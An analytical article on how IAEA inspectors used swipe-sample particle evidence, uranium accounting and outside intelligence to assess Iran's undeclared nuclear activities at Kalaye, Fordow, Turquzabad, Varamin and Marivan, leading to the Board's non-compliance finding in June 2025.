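The IAEA's ordinary authority comes from safeguards agreements, which concern nuclear material. Rauf points out that Parchin was not a "nuclear facility" in the safeguards sense, so routine inspections did not cover it. He thought the agency could enter the site through managed access under the Additional Protocol. But Iran was not applying the protocol at the time, and the 2015 sampling took place under a separate arrangement.

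In its final assessment the IAEA instead cited the UN Security Council. A June 2010 resolution had reaffirmed Iran's obligation to cooperate on possible military work and to give access without delay to all the sites, equipment, people and documents the agency requested. In July 2015 the Council provided for that resolution to end under the nuclear deal, but reaffirmed that Iran "shall cooperate fully" in resolving the outstanding issues. These obligations were specific to Iran, so inspectors in another country could not rely on them.

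Iran disputed what the agency could ask about. It told the IAEA that it had done no metalworking designed specifically for nuclear devices and was unwilling to discuss similar work for other purposes. It also said that conventional military uses of its explosives modelling were irrelevant to the agency's concerns. But inspectors can't tell whether work is conventional without learning something about it. A government may also have real military secrets in the same files, though, and an agency that could demand them on suspicion alone would have very wide powers.

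Kelley also questioned the agency's competence. He thought it was well suited to checking declarations of nuclear material but not organised to analyse intelligence or weapons design. His example was the 2011 annex, which he took to mean that the chamber was for testing systems that set off an explosive at many points. He wrote that such tests use no uranium, so uranium at Parchin would not be evidence of them. That is a fair point about those tests, but hydrodynamic and initiator tests can use uranium.

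Section T of the 2015 nuclear deal addressed part of the gap. It banned key kinds of weapons research, with or without nuclear material, and placed controls on relevant dual-use equipment. In 2018, Albright and colleagues found no evidence in the IAEA's reports that anyone had ever applied the section.

Heinonen's argument about undeclared material avoids much of this dispute. Iran must account for all its nuclear material, so even two particles of natural uranium gave the IAEA grounds to ask where they came from, although they were poor evidence of a bomb programme. A cloth covered in tungsten might have been better evidence, but under an ordinary safeguards agreement Iran could have replied that the agency had no authority to ask about tungsten.

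## Deciding where a particle came from

A government that cannot match an unexpected particle to its declared work usually offers an innocent explanation, which is sometimes true. Iran offered one in 2003 for highly enriched uranium at its centrifuge sites, and another in 2023 for particles close to weapons grade at Fordow, an underground enrichment plant. The IAEA eventually accepted most of the 2003 explanation and did not contest the 2023 one. Both times it needed much more evidence than the swipe samples that had revealed the particles.

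### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Isotopes | Number and spread | Age | Most useful further sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared enrichment at the site | A range from depleted up to the highest level reached | Many particles, densest near the equipment | No older than the work | The inside of machines, pipes and waste containers |
| Contaminated imported equipment | A match with the supplier's plant | Mostly on imported parts and whatever touched them | Older than the delivery | Similar parts that never left the supplier |
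| Brief process fluctuation | Above the plant's declared level | Few, near the point where product leaves | As young as the plant's recent product | The product cylinder, and a second swipe at the same point |
| Depleted uranium munitions | About 0.2% uranium-235 | Around targets, firing ranges and ammunition stores | Often decades | Metal fragments and soil nearby |
| Contamination carried in by people | A match with a place the visitor has worked | One or a few, often on a single cloth | Any | The inspectors' clothing, and more swipes from the same room |
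| Deliberate planting | Whatever the planter could obtain | On exposed surfaces, but not in closed spaces | Any, possibly younger than the alleged work | Sealed ducts, the inside of old machines, surfaces under old paint |

Sometimes the enrichment level rules out an explanation. Depleted uranium ammunition can't leave HEU, for example. But the other explanations can be hard to tell apart. Imported parts shed particles onto the benches and tools around them, so after a few years the contamination may be as widespread as if the host had enriched the uranium itself. Two explanations can also both be true. Iran hid centrifuge tests at the Kalaye Electric workshop, but most of the HEU there probably came from abroad.

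Iran later blamed sabotage for particles at other sites. A claim that particles were planted is especially hard to test because the planter can choose particles that suit the accusation. It is much harder to get particles inside a sealed duct or under several coats of paint, so inspectors who suspect planting should sample places that nobody could have reached recently.

A material's age can show that an account of its origin is false even when its isotopes cannot. Iran declared that the plutonium in two bottles was 12 to 16 years old and came from experiments that had ended in 1993. The IAEA (2004) reported in June that the plutonium appeared to be younger. Iran repeated its account in August, but in April 2005, according to the IAEA, it said that it had purified the solution in one bottle in 1995 and in the other in 1998. Plutonium's measured age counts from its last purification, so these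 dates could explain the younger age. Dating this plutonium was much easier than dating a single particle because the bottles held far more atoms.

### The groups of particles at Iran's centrifuge sites

Swipes in 2003 had picked up enriched uranium at Natanz as well as at Kalaye. Iran blamed centrifuge parts that it had bought through a clandestine supply network. To test this claim, the IAEA took about 300 samples at places where Iran had made, processed or stored such parts. By November 2004 it could describe several distinct groups of particles:

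| Uranium-235 | Where inspectors found it |
|---|---|
| Low enriched | On both Iranian-made and imported parts, and by far the most common type on the Iranian ones |
| About 36% (32 to 38%) | Mainly in one room at Kalaye, and on balancing machines that Iran had moved from there to another company |
| About 54% (50 to 60%) | On many imported parts and on rotors assembled from them, with some at Kalaye |
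| Up to about 70% | Among the particles on imported parts, at Kalaye and on the balancing machines |

The 54% group supported Iran's account, because the particles were on the parts that Iran had blamed for the contamination. Many particles also contained extra uranium-236, a sign of reprocessed reactor fuel. Iran had admitted to testing its centrifuges only with natural uranium, and enriching natural uranium doesn't add uranium-236, so these particles couldn't have come from the gas that Iran had declared. But the IAEA did not rule out that Iran had secretly imported other uranium or had enriched uranium without declaring it.

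The 36% group was harder to reconcile with Iran's account. In June 2004 the IAEA plotted each particle's uranium-236 against its uranium-235, and a large cluster appeared near 36% uranium-235. Inspectors had found only negligible traces of this material on imported parts, but the room and the balancing machine seemed to hold more than traces. The agency therefore thought the uranium probably hadn't come from the parts. It noted that some research reactors outside Iran use uranium enriched to 36%.

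If imported parts had contaminated the Iranian ones, both should have carried a similar mixture of uranium, but the Iranian parts carried mostly low enriched uranium. The IAEA suggested that Iran had used the same quality-control equipment on both kinds of part, which would explain how the Iranian parts became contaminated but not why so little of the HEU reached them. The IAEA also found particles of uranium enriched to 54% in the chemical traps of the Natanz pilot plant. The plant could not have made them, because it had not yet started operating when inspectors took the sample, but it was unclear how dust from imported parts had got into the traps.

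The near absence of depleted uranium at Kalaye supports Iran's case less than it seems to, because swipes can miss nuclear work that the host has admitted. Iran's admitted tests at Kalaye also produced some depleted uranium, and the swipes evidently picked up little of it. At Karaj, inspectors swiped two instruments that had measured enrichment for Iran's laser programme and found no uranium particles.

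### Comparing parts from Pakistan

Finding highly enriched uranium (HEU) on imported parts in Iran did little to show where the uranium came from, because secret enrichment in Iran could have contaminated the same parts. To distinguish these sources, the IAEA needed parts that had never been in Iran.

A rough calculation with invented percentages shows the difference between testing imported parts in Iran and testing parts still in the supplier's country. Suppose inspectors at first think foreign and Iranian origin equally likely. They might have a 90% chance of finding the HEU on imported parts in Iran if it was foreign, and a 60% chance if Iran had made it, because making it would have contaminated the parts. Finding it would then raise the probability of foreign origin only from 50% to 60%. With parts still in the supplier's country, the chance of a match might be 70% if the HEU was foreign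 and 5% if Iran had made it, so a match would raise the probability from 50% to 93%. Any realistic figures would also favour the second test.

The supplier country, which the IAEA's reports did not name, told the agency in 2004 that not all the contamination could plausibly have come from its territory, partly because the particles in Iran contained significantly more uranium-236. The country shared its own measurements but at first did not let inspectors take samples on its territory. The IAEA also compared the particles with calculations of what an enrichment plant in a possible country of origin would produce. By September 2004, the IAEA considered it plausible that the HEU at Kalaye and Natanz had not come from enrichment at those sites.

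Pakistan then sent centrifuge parts and uranium samples to the IAEA's main laboratory, according to the blog post *IAEA Receives Pakistani Centrifuge Components, Uranium Samples* (Arms Control Wonk, 2005). The parts arrived on 21 May 2005. Goldschmidt (2005), then the agency's deputy director general for safeguards, expected the swipe analysis to take about two months, and the laboratory finished it in early August. In September the IAEA concluded that the results "tend, on balance, to support" Iran's statement that most of the HEU came from abroad. Director General Mohamed ElBaradei gave the Board the same conclusion and credited Pakistan's cooperation (*Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors*).

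Nuclear Engineering International, citing the Washington Post, reported that scientists had "definitively matched" the HEU to Pakistani equipment. The IAEA's wording was more cautious and left room for some of the HEU to have come from elsewhere. Pakistan, not the inspectors, had also supplied the parts, and because the two sides had exchanged results, Pakistan would have known what a match should look like if it had wanted to fake one. But it had little reason to do so, since it had argued throughout 2004 that some of the contamination was not its own.

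The agency also looked for evidence along the supply route. In January 2005, its inspectors returned to places in a third country where Iran said the network had stored the parts, and in March they took more samples at one of them. Iran supplied shipping papers for four deliveries in 1994 and 1995. They indicated that the first parts had arrived in January 1994, nine months before the date Iran had given for its first meeting with the sellers. Iran then said that one of its representatives had also travelled in August and December 1993, and showed inspectors a passport with stamps that seemed to confirm this. The papers supported Iran's claim that it had imported parts, but they didn't detail what the shipments contained.

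Dating the particles would have been another test. In 2005, any HEU that Iran had made after its first declared test with uranium gas in 1999 would have been at most about six years old, while HEU that arrived on the parts would have been about ten years old or older. A laboratory might have told the two apart by dating several particles, but particle dating is not routine even now.

### What the comparison left open

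The 2005 conclusion covered most of the HEU but not the low enriched uranium. That was a serious gap, because a small, early centrifuge programme would be most likely to make low enriched uranium. In early 2006 the IAEA was still looking for the sources of the low enriched particles and some of the HEU (IAEA, 2006). Its September 2005 report also gives no separate explanation for the particles enriched to 36%.

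Swipes from another contaminated place, a storeroom under the roof of the Tehran Research Reactor, showed traces of uranium hexafluoride. Iran first blamed leaking cylinders, but it could no longer do so after admitting that it had used their gas in centrifuge tests. In February 2004 it said the traces came from gas that it had produced in conversion experiments and stored there in bottles in 1997 and 1998. The IAEA's experts did not find this technically plausible, and by November the agency said it could pursue the matter only if new information appeared.

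### How a cascade can overshoot

Fordow was a declared plant with working centrifuges, so it had a possible source of unexpected HEU that Kalaye did not. A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride so fast that the heavier molecules move towards the wall. Operators connect centrifuges in stages to form a cascade. Each stage passes its slightly enriched gas up to the next and its slightly depleted gas back down.

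Suppose each stage multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by α. If f is the share of uranium-235 in the feed, the share x after n stages is given approximately by:

x / (1 − x) = α^n × f / (1 − f)

This is the highest level the cascade can reach, and only if the operator draws off almost no product. In normal operation, gas leaves the top before it is enriched that far. If the operator slows the withdrawal, for example while starting the cascade, gas keeps circulating and the enrichment in the top stages rises. When withdrawal picks up again, some of the over-enriched gas may enter the product pipe.

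With α = 1.4, an illustrative value, ten stages are enough to go from 5% to 60%, and fourteen could reach 85%. A cascade that steadily produces 60% material must have more than the minimum number of stages, because drawing off product lowers the enrichment. It can therefore exceed 60% without new machines. An operator could also do this on purpose, so the physics doesn't show whether a peak was an accident.

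Swipes taken at Fordow in February 2012 had shown a smaller peak, with particles enriched to as much as 27% when Iran was supposed to be enriching to 20%. Iran told the IAEA that particles above the target "may happen for technical reasons beyond the operator's control", according to Arms Control Wonk's *Iranian HEU Traces* (2012). The agency asked for details and took more samples at the same location on 5 May, Solar Daily reported. An analysis by the Institute for Science and International Security, quoted in the Iran Times, noted that the new cascades had 17 stages instead of 15 and would tend to overshoot 20%. If each of the two extra stages raised the isotope ratio by about a fifth, they would account for the difference between 20% and 27%.

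David Albright, the institute's president, thought Iran had made the 27% particles while starting the cascade and called this "not nefarious", according to TradeArabia. But in 2023 he told The JC, a British newspaper, that Iran's claim to have produced the 83.7% particles by accident should be disregarded. Going from 20% to 27% multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by about 1.5, whereas going from 60% to 83.7% multiplies it by 3.4. Reaching 83.7% therefore required a much larger departure from normal operation, although Iran was using more advanced centrifuges by then.

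### The 83.7% particles at Fordow

In November 2022 Iran began making 60% enriched uranium at Fordow by connecting two cascades of 166 centrifuges each. One cascade had modified pipes that made it easier to change the connections. Inspectors made an unannounced visit on 16 January 2023, and later that day Iran changed how the two cascades were connected, according to the IAEA's *Cascade Interconnection Change at Fordow* (2023). The final enrichment to 60% now took place in the cascade with the modified pipes. Inspectors discovered the change on their next unannounced visit, on 21 January. Iran's safeguards agreement required it to declare the change in advance, but it had not done so.

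The next day, inspectors took swipe samples at the point where the operator samples the product. The laboratory found uranium particles enriched to as much as 83.7% uranium-235, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023). The undeclared reconnection of the cascades made this result look more suspicious, because someone who wanted to test how high the cascades could enrich might well reconnect them first. But reconnecting them could also disturb the gas flow and cause an accidental peak in enrichment.

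In its 20 February letter to the IAEA, Iran said that "unintended fluctuations" may have occurred when it started 60% production in November 2022, or while workers were replacing the feed cylinder. It did not blame a test or the reconnection. A website linked to the government instead blamed an inspector's error or a deliberate political act, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2023). A spokesman for Iran's nuclear programme publicly dismissed the finding as a particle too small to see under a microscope. The method measures microscopic particles, so size is a poor objection, and the IAEA had reported more than one particle.

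On 26 February, inspectors sampled the uranium in the product cylinder and measured an enrichment of up to 60%. The cylinder had been collecting product since November, so its contents were a rough average of the plant's entire 60% production. By mid-February Iran had made 19.2 kilograms of this product. If 2 kilograms had been at 83.7% and the rest at exactly 60%, the average would have been about 62.5%. But a few grams at 83.7% would not have measurably changed the average, and inspectors could not tell from the cylinder whether Iran had collected highly enriched gas somewhere else.

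The IAEA therefore asked for operating data. Between 22 February and 19 March, Iran supplied records and explanations in several meetings, and the agency checked them against its own findings. In its May report, the IAEA (2023) said it had told Iran on 30 March that the information was "not inconsistent" with Iran's explanation and that it had no further questions at that stage. The agency had also found no sign that Iran was accumulating uranium enriched above 60% at Fordow. These findings did not confirm that the peak was accidental. Unless the operating records showed what the operators had done, a short deliberate test might have left much the same evidence if all its product went into the ordinary cylinder.

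The agency said it could rule out diversion only after its next physical inventory, in which inspectors check all the nuclear material at a plant against the accounts. Iran estimated that it fed 775.0 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride into the Fordow cascades from 12 February to 12 May 2023. Its estimates of product, waste and material left in the process add up to 775.1 kilograms. An operator can make estimates balance on paper, so inspectors have to measure the material themselves. They did so in late April and early May, and were still evaluating the results when the agency reported later in May.

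Other evidence could have narrowed down when the peak occurred. If inspectors had swiped the same point in December and found nothing above 60%, Iran's explanation that the particles dated from November would have looked much weaker. A continuous enrichment monitor on the product pipe might have recorded the peak. The IAEA had one at Natanz but removed it in June 2022 at Iran's request. Dating the particles would not have helped, because a micrometre-wide particle made in November would have given only about two more thorium counts than one made in January.

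### What one visit could have settled

If Iran had allowed inspectors into Kalaye only once, in August 2003, they would still have found HEU. But they could not have linked the 36% particles to the balancing machines, which Iran had moved elsewhere.

The most useful comparison, however, used parts that Pakistan sent to Vienna, so it did not require another visit to Iran. An agency can therefore test a claim that contamination was imported even after a single visit, if it has enough swipes to identify distinct groups of particles and the supplier cooperates. The claim is much harder to check when the host blames an unnamed or hostile supplier.

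What inspectors could have learned from a single visit to Fordow would have depended heavily on its date. On 16 January, they would have seen the cascades connected as declared. If they had come on 22 January instead, they could have swiped the product point, sampled the cylinder, recorded the pipe connections and copied the operating data, but they would have had to do all this before they knew about the 83.7% particles. Inspectors actually sampled the cylinder five weeks after the swipe, and could do so only because Iran was still using it.

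Inspectors who expect no second visit should therefore routinely collect comparison samples and records. At Fordow, this might have been enough to show that the product in the cylinder was no more than 60% enriched. It would not have given inspectors earlier observations to check Iran's records against, or a second count to show whether any uranium had left the plant.

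## Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan: from particles to a finding

In 2019 and 2020, IAEA inspectors visited three places that Iran had never declared and found particles of processed uranium at each. Turquzabad was a warehouse yard in Tehran, Varamin was the site of a demolished plant, and Marivan was an explosives test site near the town of Abadeh. In June 2025, the IAEA's Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, partly because Iran had not credibly explained the particles.

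The inspectors chose these places using outside information. The IAEA attributes some of it to unnamed third parties. Iran says the information came from Israel, which had seized Iran's nuclear archive. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) says the IAEA now has the whole archive.

The fullest official account is the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), an assessment of 31 May 2025 often cited by its document number, GOV/2025/25. It gives these dates for the clean-up and the visits:

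| Place | Clean-up or demolition | Inspectors' visit | Particles found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turquzabad | July 2018 to February 2019 | 22 February 2019 | Processed natural uranium, low enriched uranium and slightly depleted uranium |
| Varamin | January to May 2004 | 28 September 2020 | Processed natural uranium |
| Marivan, support buildings | July to December 2019 | 27 August 2020 | Depleted uranium |
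| Marivan, explosives test area | December 2020 to January 2021 | 27 August 2020 | None reported |

### Turquzabad

Israel gave the IAEA information about Turquzabad in the summer of 2018, while shipping containers were still there, according to Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2019), in *Presence of Undeclared Natural Uranium at the Turquz-Abad Nuclear Weaponization Storage Location*. The agency did not ask to visit. On 27 September, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly that the yard had held nuclear equipment in 15 containers. He said Iran had removed 15 kilograms of radioactive material and spread it around Tehran. Satellite images show almost all the containers had gone by then.

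Albright and colleagues called this a lost opportunity. The IAEA says it watched the yard on satellite images but did not raise the public claims with Iran because it could not confirm them at first. An agency that acted on every accusation by a hostile government would be easy to misuse. But the wait meant that inspectors missed the chance to swipe the inside of the containers.

In January 2019 the IAEA asked Iran whether it had kept nuclear material at the yard, and Iran said no. The satellite images show that someone was meanwhile spreading soil or crushed rock over places where containers had stood, then putting rubble on top. The volume of rubble peaked on 19 February, three days before the inspectors arrived.

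The inspectors still found several particles of processed natural uranium. Their composition suggested that they came from conversion, which chemically turns uranium concentrate into other compounds, such as uranium hexafluoride. Further analysis found slightly depleted particles and low enriched ones containing uranium-236, a sign of reactor fuel. The IAEA first told Iran about these particles in September 2020, 18 months after the visit, and noted that they resembled the contamination on Iran's imported centrifuge parts. Some contained as much as 18% uranium-235. The agency has no assessment of where the low enriched particles came from.

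Iran said the yard dealt in scrap metal and might have received equipment from declared nuclear sites. It pointed to one piece as a possible source, which its uranium conversion plant at Esfahan had once used and the Bandar Abbas uranium plant had later sold. The IAEA took samples at both plants to test this explanation. The Turquzabad particles lacked key impurities that were common at Bandar Abbas, so the agency rejected it.

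Diplomats reportedly said that laboratories had also dated two of the particles to 2004 or earlier. Albright and colleagues used this to rule out Bandar Abbas as the source, because that plant did not begin full operation until 2006. The date is weaker evidence than the missing impurities, because thorium left over from the ore makes uranium look older than it is. Uranium ore contains about 0.3 atoms of thorium-230 for every atom of uranium-234. If a mill leaves one ten-thousandth of that thorium in its product, the uranium looks about 11 years too old.

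Nobody outside Iran knows what happened to everything in the yard. The IAEA assessed that Iran dismantled some containers there in 2018 and may have moved others away intact. Iran said it had cut up all the containers and sent the metal to a smelter, which it invited inspectors to visit. In April 2025 it showed them a video of how quickly workers could dismantle such a container. The agency was willing to take samples at the smelter but pointed out that samples there could not show where the yard's particles came from or where the containers' contents had gone.

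### Varamin

The IAEA located Varamin by matching ground photographs with commercial satellite images. Iran did not answer the agency's questions in August 2019 and refused it access in January 2020. That June the Board called on Iran to cooperate, and in August Iran agreed to visits to both Varamin and Marivan. Inspectors reached Varamin about eight months after the first request. They probably lost little evidence to the delay, since most of the buildings had been gone for 16 years.

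The swipes picked up particles of processed natural uranium. These were consistent with the IAEA's conclusion that Varamin was a pilot plant for processing uranium ore, but they could not show when the plant operated or how large it was. The agency assessed that the plant was set up in 1997 under the Physics Research Centre, the defence organisation based at Lavisan-Shian. It thought the plant processed ore from the Gchine mine near Bandar Abbas between 1999 and 2003. The plant produced uranium oxide and possibly, on a laboratory scale, uranium tetrafluoride and uranium hexafluoride.

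According to the agency, when the plant closed, workers sorted the equipment and shipped it out in 13 containers, five of which they considered "essential". One of these held several small cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, heavily contaminated and possibly full. The equipment also included chemicals for extracting uranium, compounds containing fluorine, and radiation monitors. Swipes taken in 2020 could not have shown how workers classified containers in 2004, so the agency almost certainly got this account from documents or from people who knew the plant.

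Iran said the site had produced sodium sulphate, an industrial salt, until 2004, and stopped because production was unprofitable. The IAEA replied that neither its samples nor the satellite images supported this. Iran fairly answered that failing to find the salt does not prove nobody made it. Sodium sulphate dissolves easily in water, and the ground had been exposed to 16 winters, but a salt plant would not explain the uranium.

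The IAEA concluded that the containers from Varamin went to Turquzabad and stayed there until 2018. Iran objects that this rests on a single poor-quality satellite image. The agency also cites the samples from both places, but it has not given an isotopic signature that would distinguish Varamin's uranium from other natural uranium processed in Iran. The particles therefore only modestly support the claim that these particular containers moved from Varamin to Turquzabad.

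### Marivan

Marivan had an explosives test area with bunkers and, nearby, a group of support buildings. The IAEA identified the site partly from the outline of the mountains in photographs. In July 2019 it asked Iran to stop demolishing the support buildings, but the demolition continued until December. When inspectors arrived in August 2020, they could not enter the control bunker. A few months later that bunker was gone too. Iran said it had demolished the bunkers after unknown people looted them.

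The swipes from the support area picked up depleted uranium, and Iran's explanation for it changed. In 2021 Iran told the IAEA that the buildings had served a mine run by an organisation from another country. That country replied that Iran's information showed no link between the organisation's work and the particles. In 2022 Iran said it had never produced uranium of this type and suggested that someone had planted it. In 2023 it suggested that the particles came from "laboratory instruments and equipment" used by miners in the 1960s and 1970s, according to The National (2023).

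The IAEA called the last of these a possible explanation and said it had no further questions about the particles. The US government complained in *U.S. Statement* (2023) that Iran had offered no evidence for that explanation. Old equipment is a plausible source, because manufacturers use depleted uranium to shield radiation sources. But the IAEA noted that an explosively driven neutron source, a type of neutron initiator, can also contain depleted uranium.

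The IAEA's main concern about Marivan was explosive testing, and it did not depend on the particles. The agency assessed that Iran carried out several explosive tests there in 2003, four of them with full-size hemispherical implosion systems. Iran also tested a blast shield for neutron detectors on 15 April 2003, apparently to prepare for later tests that might use nuclear material. The agency does not know whether the later tests took place.

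### The missing uranium

Another part of the case came from the uranium accounts of a declared laboratory. Between 1995 and 2000, Iran secretly made natural uranium metal at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories in Tehran. It declared the work in 2003, but the IAEA could not accurately measure the uranium in the waste at the time. The agency sealed the material and relied on Iran's figure.

In 2022 Iran took metal and waste declared to contain 302.7 kilograms of natural uranium to the Esfahan conversion plant and dissolved it, which finally made an accurate measurement possible. Nearly all the laboratory's uranium had come from a single foreign supplier and contained a known level of uranium-236. The IAEA found a lower level in the dissolved uranium, so uranium from another source must have mixed with it. If the other uranium contains no uranium-236, the calculation is simple:

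laboratory's share of the uranium = uranium-236 level in the mixture / uranium-236 level in the laboratory's uranium

Suppose the tank held 300 kilograms of uranium and its uranium-236 level was 10% below the laboratory's. Then 270 kilograms came from the laboratory and 30 from elsewhere. If Iran had declared 300 kilograms from the laboratory, 30 kilograms of that would be missing.

Iran said the tank already contained some uranium from earlier work. That could explain the extra uranium, but not why the laboratory's waste held less than Iran had declared. Iran also argued that nothing could be missing because the IAEA had kept the material under seal since 2003. But the seals show only that nobody removed material after 2003, not that Iran's original figure was correct. Iran submitted corrected accounts in February 2024 and withdrew them that October.

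The IAEA concluded that Iran had held more undeclared uranium metal than the roughly 10 kilograms the agency had already linked to Lavisan-Shian. It assessed that workers at Lavisan-Shian used some of the metal to make neutron sources, and that Iran tested these with explosives on 15 February and 3 July 2003. The first date matches that of the Parchin experiment described in an archive document. If the IAEA took the date from the archive, the match does not independently confirm that the document is genuine.

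The agency then compared particles from the dissolved material with those from Turquzabad. Some natural uranium particles from both places had the same distinctive levels of uranium-234 and uranium-236. This is the best isotopic evidence in the case, because it links the yard to a particular batch of imported uranium. It does not prove that Iran stored the missing metal there, since contaminated equipment from the laboratory would leave the same particles. The IAEA's conclusion allows for either.

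Iran had little opportunity to answer this point. The IAEA acknowledged that it had told Iran about the match only recently and that Iran might need more time. Iran said it had received no information about it.

### What the swipes added

| The IAEA's conclusion | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Processed uranium had reached all three places | Swipe samples |
| Turquzabad held material or equipment from the Jabr Ibn Hayan experiments | Isotopes in the swipe samples, compared with uranium from the laboratory |
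| Containers left Turquzabad in 2018 | Satellite images |
| Varamin was a pilot conversion plant | Documents and other outside information, with support from samples and satellite images |
| Iran tested implosion systems at Marivan | Photographs and other outside information, with support from satellite images and the inspectors' visit |
| Some of the laboratory's uranium is missing | Nuclear accounts and measurements of dissolved waste |

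Without the other evidence, the particles would have established only the first two conclusions, and the second would also have required comparison samples from the laboratory. The particles could not show that anyone had worked on a bomb. Establishing that uranium had been present would not explain how it got there.

The swipes also tested the outside information. If someone had forged documents about three arbitrary places, inspectors might not have found processed uranium at all of them. If stray particles would turn up at 20% of comparable sites in Iran, the chance of finding them at three unrelated sites would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. At a rate of 50%, it would be 12.5%. Nobody knows the true rate, and it may not be small in a country that processes a lot of uranium. Behrouz Kamalvandi, a spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation, dismissed the Turquzabad finding by saying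 that "particles can fly anywhere."

Three positive results are much less surprising if whoever forged the documents also planted the uranium. Iran's claim that the intelligence was fabricated therefore relies heavily on its claim of sabotage.

### Why Marivan came back

The IAEA declared the question of Marivan's particles "no longer outstanding at this stage" in May 2023, having done the same for Lavisan-Shian in 2022. Iran took this to mean the files were closed. The agency said it had used every available measure and had no questions left except those Iran would not answer. It stressed that "no longer outstanding" did not mean "resolved", and it did not change its assessment of the explosive tests.

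In November 2024, the Board asked for a full account of past and present issues, so the resulting assessment covered all four places. The agency concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. It said that from 2009 to 2018 Iran had kept unknown nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both from that programme at Turquzabad.

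The IAEA found that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, but did not include Marivan in that finding. This is consistent with its decision in 2023. The agency had accepted that the depleted uranium might have an innocent explanation, and it did not know whether Iran had carried out the planned tests.

But an outsider could easily read the phrase "no longer outstanding" as an acquittal, so Iran had reason to complain when the agency repeated the allegations in more detail two years later.

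### Iran's reply

Iran answered the assessment in June 2025 with a note, *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which the IAEA circulated as INFCIRC/1297. Iran argued that saboteurs had contaminated the sites, that the agency had relied on fabricated information from Israel, and that traces from more than two decades ago posed no present danger.

#### Sabotage

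Iran raised the possibility of sabotage in 2022 and gave more detail at a meeting in Tehran on 28 May 2025, three days before the IAEA issued its assessment. Iran described a secret network of Iranians, some with dual nationality, working with citizens of at least three foreign countries. As evidence, it provided official documents in Persian, information from Western media and printouts of two emails. The IAEA judged that this evidence did not substantiate the claim.

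Israel might have been able to plant the uranium particles at Turquzabad, since it had managed to remove an archive from Tehran. But anyone who planted them would have needed several kinds of uranium, including particles that matched the Jabr Ibn Hayan batch. They could have obtained those only from Iran's own material or contaminated equipment, or from uranium with the same origin. Planting also does not explain why containers left the yard or why somebody covered the ground just before the inspectors came.

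Security camera footage might have settled part of the dispute. Inspectors saw an unusually large number of cameras on a warehouse at Turquzabad and later asked whether they had recorded any saboteurs. Iran said it had installed them only after Netanyahu's speech, so they could not have filmed anything earlier. The IAEA said that photographs, including some in Iranian media, showed cameras there before the speech. Iran denied that Iranian media had published any such photographs and said the agency had never shown it the photographs. The IAEA's assessment mentions them but does not reproduce them.

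Swipes from inside the containers would have been the best test of Iran's claim of sabotage. If they had been clean while the ground outside carried uranium, the claim would have looked much stronger. Because the containers were removed, inspectors could not run that test, and Iran lost evidence that might have helped it.

#### Information from a hostile state

Iran objected that the IAEA had based its main conclusions on documents and photographs from Israel, Iran's "arch enemy". Iran has good reason to worry, because Israel wanted tougher action against it and outsiders cannot check how Israel selected the documents.

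However, the agency checked the material. It compared the photographs with satellite images, and inspectors at Marivan and Varamin recognised the terrain and the buildings that remained. Neither the measurements of the laboratory's waste nor the laboratory work on the swipes depended on Israeli documents.

Iran's objection is stronger for details that no inspector could check, such as the 13 containers or the number of implosion tests. Iran said, for example, that the IAEA had never asked it about the uranium hexafluoride cylinders at Varamin before accusing it of having them. The assessment rarely identifies which source supports which detail, so readers cannot tell how much of it would still be supported if the archive turned out to be misleading.

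#### Old files and present danger

Iran pointed out that the Board had closed its investigation of past weapons work in December 2015, but the Board did not release Iran from its duty to declare nuclear material. Iran agreed in the joint statement of August 2020 that the new questions concerned only nuclear material and activities covered by safeguards.

The IAEA's own assessment partly supports Iran's argument that the traces pose no present danger. The agency reported no credible indications of an ongoing undeclared programme of this kind. The known amount of uranium metal was also small. Ten kilograms of natural uranium would yield only about 45 grams enriched to 90%, far too little for a bomb.

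But some of the evidence was much more recent than Iran suggested. The containers left Turquzabad in 2018, and the IAEA could not determine whether the nuclear material from Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad had been used up, mixed with declared material or kept outside safeguards. Conversion equipment might also be reusable. The old traces are good evidence that Iran's declarations were incomplete but weak evidence of a current weapons programme.

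### The Board's finding

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board adopted a resolution finding Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Nineteen members voted for it, according to MyJoyOnline. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 members abstained and two did not vote, DW reported.

The Board based the finding on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material and activities. It did not have to prove that Iran had built part of a bomb in 2003, or even where each particle came from. Once the swipes had shown processed uranium at places Iran had never declared, Iran had to explain it, and the Board judged that it had not. In the resolution, the Board again demanded explanations for the particles at Varamin and Turquzabad, and asked where the material or contaminated equipment was now.

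The Board also found that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material to weapons. The Board said the matter raised questions for the UN Security Council, but put off deciding when to send the Council a formal report. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges at Fordow.

A year later, in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of United Nations* (2026), the Board regretted that Iran had still not remedied its non-compliance. By then the IAEA's larger problem was that Iran had not let inspectors return to the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

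## What longer and wider access adds: Syria and Iran since 2025

After swipes showed that uranium had been at Turquzabad, the Board asked Iran where the material or equipment was now. Inspectors could not learn that from particles left in a yard. They have other tools for such questions, but most depend on repeated visits or on a host willing to talk. In 2024 Syria began to open places it had kept closed to the IAEA for 16 years. Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed enrichment plants since June 2025.

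### What the other tools are for

| Tool | What inspectors can learn | What they need from the host |
|---|---|---|
| Material accounting | How much there is, and whether any is missing | Records, and a chance to weigh and measure everything |
| Seals | Whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit | A return visit to check the seal |
| Cameras | What moved, and when | Equipment left running, and access to the recordings |
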